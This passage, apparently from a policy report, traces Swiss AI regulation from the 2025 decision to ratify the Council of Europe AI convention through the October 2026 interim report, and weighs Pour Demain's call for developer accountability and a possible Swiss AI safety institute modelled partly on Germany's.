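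The article appeared in time for officials to consider it, as the FOJ took account of developments until the end of August 2024. OFCOM's list of literature does not include it, but that list is short and consists mostly of government documents. The overview does not name Pour Demain among the organisations consulted either. However, OFCOM held several meetings on the overview through the Plateforme Tripartite, a forum open to anyone interested, and Pour Demain could have contributed there without being mentioned in the final report. The overview lists the countries that took part in the treaty talks but no organisations, so it cannot show whether Pour Demain was involved. Marti's article shows that Pour Demain knew the convention well, but not that it helped to write it.

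### The decision and the first reactions

On 12 February 2025 the government chose to ratify the convention and to continue regulating AI in sectors such as health care and transport (Federal Council, *AI regulation*, 2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that changes to the law would be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in key areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection, that the convention would apply primarily to state actors, and that non-binding measures would supplement the law. This plan is closest to the minimum version of the convention option, and it gives sectoral rules more weight than most of the agencies in OFCOM's survey had wanted.

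The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision the same day. Its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025) argues that many Swiss laws are already fit for AI and that the state should correct specific gaps without restricting the technology itself. It rejects a law modelled on the EU AI Act because strict or detailed rules could slow innovation and put Swiss companies at a disadvantage. It quotes the overview's statement that Swiss law is in principle a stable foundation, but leaves out the next sentence, in which the officials conclude that current rules cannot satisfactorily meet the government's objectives.

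The federation also wants Swiss rules to be compatible with the EU's, so that no new trade barriers arise. This is difficult to combine with rejecting the AI Act's approach. According to the Federal Office of Communications, the EU would extend mutual recognition to AI only if Swiss law contained equivalent obligations in key respects. In Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?*, Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at MLL Legal, instead recommended a general law closely aligned with the Act, because Swiss companies active in the EU would have to comply with it anyway. This is a good argument for exporters but not for companies that sell only in Switzerland, and the officials could not estimate how many AI products those companies had.

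AlgorithmWatch called the decision "a step in the right direction" but "timid and not very far-sighted". It wanted faster action to protect people's rights and make AI more sustainable, and it warned about the growing power of a few large AI companies. This last concern partly overlaps with Marti's, since a few large companies develop most of the leading general-purpose models. But AlgorithmWatch objected to their market dominance, whereas Marti wanted them to be accountable for the technology they supply.

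Swissinfo does not quote Pour Demain in its report on the reactions, but Marti's article suggests that the organisation would have supported ratification and found the plan incomplete. In *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, the law firm Wenger Vieli identifies a similar gap, noting that existing Swiss law has hardly any tools against risks that could seriously harm whole societies or economies. It adds that the government's approach still leaves room for risk-based rules like those of the EU, and even for bans.

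## March 2025 to December 2026: drafting the Swiss rules, and the case for frontier-AI measures and a safety institute

Albert Rösti, the Federal Councillor in charge of communications, signed the AI convention for Switzerland on 27 March 2025. Parliament still has to approve the treaty before it binds the country, and also has to pass the law that carries it out. The convention's effect in Switzerland depends largely on how that law is drafted.

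### What the government would commit to

In spring 2025 Min Li Marti filed interpellation 25.3199, asking in its title whether an already weakened treaty was about to be weakened further. She cited civil society organisations' accusation that negotiators had watered the treaty down under American pressure, with Switzerland's help. datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)* contains her nine questions and the government's reply of 14 May 2025.

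The Federal Council replied that it had achieved the aims of its September 2022 negotiating mandate. It said negotiators had chosen the flexible wording on private companies to suit different legal systems and let more countries ratify. This comes close to conceding the point, since wording that suits more legal systems usually requires less of each. The Council did not comment on the alleged American pressure.

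The Council was more open about its plans for Swiss law. Private companies would have to answer for their systems "where necessary" if fundamental rights were at stake. Bans on practices such as social scoring remained possible, though the Council thought it too early to name any. It rejected a general product safety law for AI but left room for technical rules in particular sectors.

None of the nine questions dealt specifically with general-purpose models. The closest was about training data, which the Council said it would examine separately because the convention did not directly cover it. The Council therefore left open whether companies that develop models would have any duties under the new law.

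### The working day of October 2025

That question came up on 27 October 2025, when the FOJ brought together about 60 people to discuss how to implement the convention. *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'IA* (2025), a summary from the Office fédéral de la justice (the FOJ's French name), lists David Marti of Pour Demain among the participants. Others included Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, Angela Anthamatten of economiesuisse, representatives of Google and Microsoft, and Gerhard Andrey, who had taken over the motion for AI monitoring.

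The participants worked on nine themes: impact assessment, "red lines" (bans and moratoria), democracy, equality, automated decisions, technical standards and codes of conduct, supervision, transparency, and innovation and research. Most favoured restrained regulation built on existing law, and several groups opposed a separate AI act. Participants disagreed about how closely Switzerland should follow the EU and whether the same basic rules should apply to the state and companies.

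For advanced AI, the most important disagreement was about who should have duties. The FOJ explained that they would fall mainly on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system or make it available on their own responsibility. This followed from the government's decision not to regulate AI as a product. The FOJ then asked whether developers and suppliers should have duties too.

Several groups said yes, arguing that the largest risks arise while a company designs and trains a system. The supervision group wanted the state to oversee the providers of large models, on which many other applications depend. The democracy group suggested an independent "Swissmedic for AI", named after the Swiss medicines regulator, to set transparency and documentation duties.

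The group on automated decisions disagreed about how to divide responsibility. Some members wanted developers to have secondary duties, since small companies often cannot afford a thorough risk analysis. Others wanted the main responsibility to stay with deployers, who choose what a system is used for. Both points are sound, and they are compatible if each party is responsible for what it controls.

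The Office fédéral de la justice attributes these views to groups or unnamed participants, so David Marti's own contributions cannot be identified. He had argued a year earlier for accountability where the technology originates, but several groups reached similar conclusions. The list proves that Pour Demain had direct access to the officials drafting the law, but not that Marti changed anyone's mind.

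Participants also proposed a competence centre or a permanent working group to pool knowledge and follow new developments. This idea resembles the AI monitoring that Reatch and Pour Demain proposed in 2022, but again nothing indicates which participants suggested it. The FOJ promised to take the results into account, but warned that they were not representative.

### Parliament's attempts to regulate AI

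Parliament came closest to imposing a duty on model developers when it debated copyright. Motion 24.4596, by Petra Gössi of the Liberals, called for better protection of intellectual property against misuse by AI. Its original text would have required developers to get permission before training a model on protected works. The Council of States adopted it without opposition, but speakers in the National Council did not support that wording in September 2025.

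Swico (2025), the association of Swiss IT companies, argued that the original motion would have made it practically impossible to develop, train and sell large language models from Switzerland. Swico's members have an interest in defeating such a rule, but the effect Swico describes is plausible. A company can train its model in another country and still offer it to Swiss customers. A duty that applied to every model on the Swiss market, wherever it was trained, would be harder to avoid.

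Andrey had more success with a postulate on AI in cybersecurity (23.3861), which led to a government report on 12 December 2025. In the report, available from the Swiss Parliament, the Federal Council wrote that AI already surpassed human abilities in many areas and that its development was probably only beginning. In 2016 it had thought AI's opportunities and risks could hardly be foreseen. But the report imposed no duties on AI developers.

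In June 2026 Farah Rumy, a Social Democrat, filed an interpellation on how the planned AI law would deal with deepfakes (26.3607; Swiss Parliament, 2026). Members of both chambers have also formed a parliamentary group on AI. *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus* (Bühlmann) reports that the group has nearly 30 members and wants to bring practical knowledge into the debate before the new rules arrive. Such a group is an obvious audience for a think tank without votes or a large membership.

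### The interim report of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the government published an interim report on the work. The draft act will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery. These subjects largely match the gaps the FOJ found when it compared Swiss law with the convention. The list leaves open whether developers will have their own duties, and it does not include frontier models as a separate item.

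The consultation will now begin in spring 2027. A draft was originally due by the end of 2026, and in November 2025 the FOJ still expected the consultation to open at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The delay is short compared with the rest of the legislative process. The revised Data Protection Act took almost seven years from consultation to entry into force, and at that pace the AI law would take effect around the end of 2033.

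Much of the remaining work will be voluntary, with OFCOM coordinating sector dialogues, guidelines, industry standards and company commitments. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* describes the first two results, a survey of AI measures across federal agencies and a "toolkit" for associations and companies that want to write an AI code. The toolkit has model clauses at three levels of detail, so a small firm can adopt a few principles and a bank can write a full set of procedures.

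One advantage of voluntary codes is that an association can revise them in months. But OFCOM's toolkit is for organisations that use AI. A Swiss insurer, for example, can promise to check a chatbot's letters before sending them, but it cannot guarantee that the chatbot's American developer has tested it properly.

### What Pour Demain has asked for

David Marti's 2024 call for developers to be held accountable is still the clearest statement of Pour Demain's position on this problem. A Swiss law that placed duties only on deployers would not meet his demand, even if it fully satisfied the convention.

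His demand for accountability is not a plan for a Swiss AI safety institute. Parliament could impose duties on developers and have an existing authority enforce them, or the government could set up an institute that tests models without imposing any duties. The 2022 white paper contains no such plan either, since it appeared a year before Britain founded its institute. Neither work shows that Pour Demain proposed a particular budget, set of powers or threshold for frontier models.

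The two ideas are nevertheless linked in practice. If the law required developers to assess their models, officials would have to judge whether the assessments were any good. They could not rely on the developer's report alone, just as a medicines regulator could not rely on a manufacturer's summary of its own trials. Switzerland would need people who could run tests, or at least find the weaknesses in other people's tests.

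### The German institute

Germany faced a similar choice. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The decision carried out a commitment from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU agreed to support such institutes and connect them with one another. Switzerland did not join that agreement, so it has no comparable commitment.

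DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, presented the British institute as the model. Germany started on a smaller scale. The German institute began work in Berlin on 31 August with a "virtual" core made up of the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026).

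Building on existing agencies saves time, but the Federal Network Agency is a regulator. Some German supporters of an institute wanted it only to advise, because they expected companies to share sensitive information more readily with a body that didn't regulate them.

Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, wants the institute to identify new technology and security-relevant capabilities early, and to let others respond to actual threats. It also wants research on keeping advanced systems under control, and close cooperation with foreign institutes and the EU's AI Office. Pour Demain's monitoring proposal also aimed to detect developments early, but its worked example in 2022 counted the hospitals that used a tool. A German-style institute would examine what a model can do, including capabilities that no hospital has used yet.

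### Would Switzerland gain from its own?

A faulty AI model can harm a country that didn't build it, so there is a case for a Swiss institute even though Switzerland, like Germany, has few frontier developers. Swiss power companies and hospitals will use foreign models, and the experts Pour Demain interviewed in 2023 already lacked ways to evaluate AI products. An institute could provide tests suited to Swiss conditions, such as a test of how reliably a model handles medical notes in Swiss German. It would have much less influence over how developers design their models.

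Access to the models is a harder problem. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* reports that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. CERTAIN, a German research centre for trusted AI, treats this as a reason for Germany to act. But Japan, Singapore and several other countries had institutes by then and were not involved, so having an institute does not guarantee access. Companies seem to grant early access to institutes with unusual expertise, and a new Swiss body would need years to reach that level, if it ever did.

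Switzerland could try to compel access by law. The EU AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, but Swiss authorities do not have that power. A similar Swiss law would give them less leverage than the AI Office has, because a developer unwilling to comply could delay its product in a market of nine million people. An institute could still test any released model, including those with downloadable weights, without special permission. It would find problems later than Britain's institute does, but early enough to warn, for example, a hospital that has not yet signed a contract.

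Swiss universities could do much of this work. *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (About Switzerland, 2026) points to research at ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal institutes of technology, and to the country's supercomputing infrastructure. Swiss researchers also cooperate with the team behind Singapore's Sea-Lion language models, according to Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI*.

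Universities are a poor substitute for a public body for two reasons. Their researchers need to publish, but a company will share an unreleased model only if the tester can keep its weaknesses secret. ETH Zurich and EPFL have also developed their own Swiss language model, so they should not be the only ones to judge whether it is safe.

Foreign institutes could cover other parts of the work. If Britain finds that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, that finding also applies in Switzerland, and repeating the test would waste money. But Britain has no duty to share its confidential findings and no reason to study how a model describes a Swiss referendum. Switzerland would be better placed to ask for results if it had some of its own to offer.

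Cost is a reason to keep a Swiss institute small. Britain started the taskforce that became its institute with £100 million. In September 2026, Swiss IT Magazine reported that the Swiss administration had two million francs to develop the measures in its AI strategy and was dropping two of the measures for lack of money. Switzerland could afford a few specialists in an existing federal office, who would commission tests from universities and exchange results with foreign institutes. They could start before the AI law takes effect.

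Such a team would resemble Germany's first phase and the division of labour in the 2022 white paper. It would also address the concern of Kevin Baum, a CERTAIN board member who co-wrote an early concept for the German institute and warned against adding another centre to a fragmented field.

### Lean rules and other priorities

economiesuisse would start from the law that Switzerland already has. It set out this view in economiesuisse's *L'IA en Suisse* (2023), thirteen days after the government ordered the overview, and called in the subtitle for "instruments qui ont fait leurs preuves" (proven instruments). Several groups at the FOJ's working day agreed, and named the laws on data protection, product safety and product liability as a basis.

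This approach works well where AI performs an old task in a new way, such as sorting job applications, but it is less convincing for general-purpose models. The Swiss Product Liability Act, for example, covers movable goods, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes software. Advocates of lean rules could answer that parliament should amend the act, which would be a smaller step than creating a new authority. They would be right about compensation after an accident, but liability law does not reveal in advance whether a model is dangerous.

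Rösti's department coordinates the voluntary measures, and the government defends mixing binding and voluntary rules as a way to keep up with rapid change. Ottavia Masserini of digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digitalisation, told Swissinfo in 2025 that self-regulation and little bureaucracy would spare companies "unnecessary constraints". An institute without regulatory powers fits this approach better than a duty on developers, since it would require little of companies beyond their cooperation. The state would still have to fund it, and economiesuisse could reasonably ask why Switzerland should pay for tests that Britain and Germany already carry out.

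The Swiss branch of AlgorithmWatch wants stricter rules than economiesuisse does, but a frontier institute would address only some of the concerns it raised in February 2025. A program that wrongly refuses someone a benefit may be simple software that such an institute would never examine. The draft act's subjects, especially non-discrimination and transparency, are therefore closer to AlgorithmWatch's concerns than to David Marti's.

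The FOJ treats sustainability, another of AlgorithmWatch's concerns, as outside its mandate because the convention does not cover it. But the Federal Council supported a postulate (24.4679) by Fabien Fivaz of the Greens on how much electricity AI consumes.

### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next international AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as the government's delegate. It will be the fifth in a series that began in Britain in 2023. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by OFCOM (BAKOM in German), gives two priorities: using AI for prosperity, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe.

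Internal papers show that the government also had more local reasons for holding the summit. According to BAKOM (2026), the summit could strengthen Geneva at a time of crisis for international organisations and draw attention to Switzerland's own language model. Neither aim requires a safety institute, although a host that wants to be taken seriously on safety would benefit from experts who test models.

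ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) found that many of the people it consulted were tired of summits that end in declarations. They asked for practical results such as audit templates and pilot projects, and several wanted Switzerland to offer "proof of implementation". Switzerland's AI law will not provide that proof by June 2027, because the consultation on it will open only that spring and may still be running when the summit begins.
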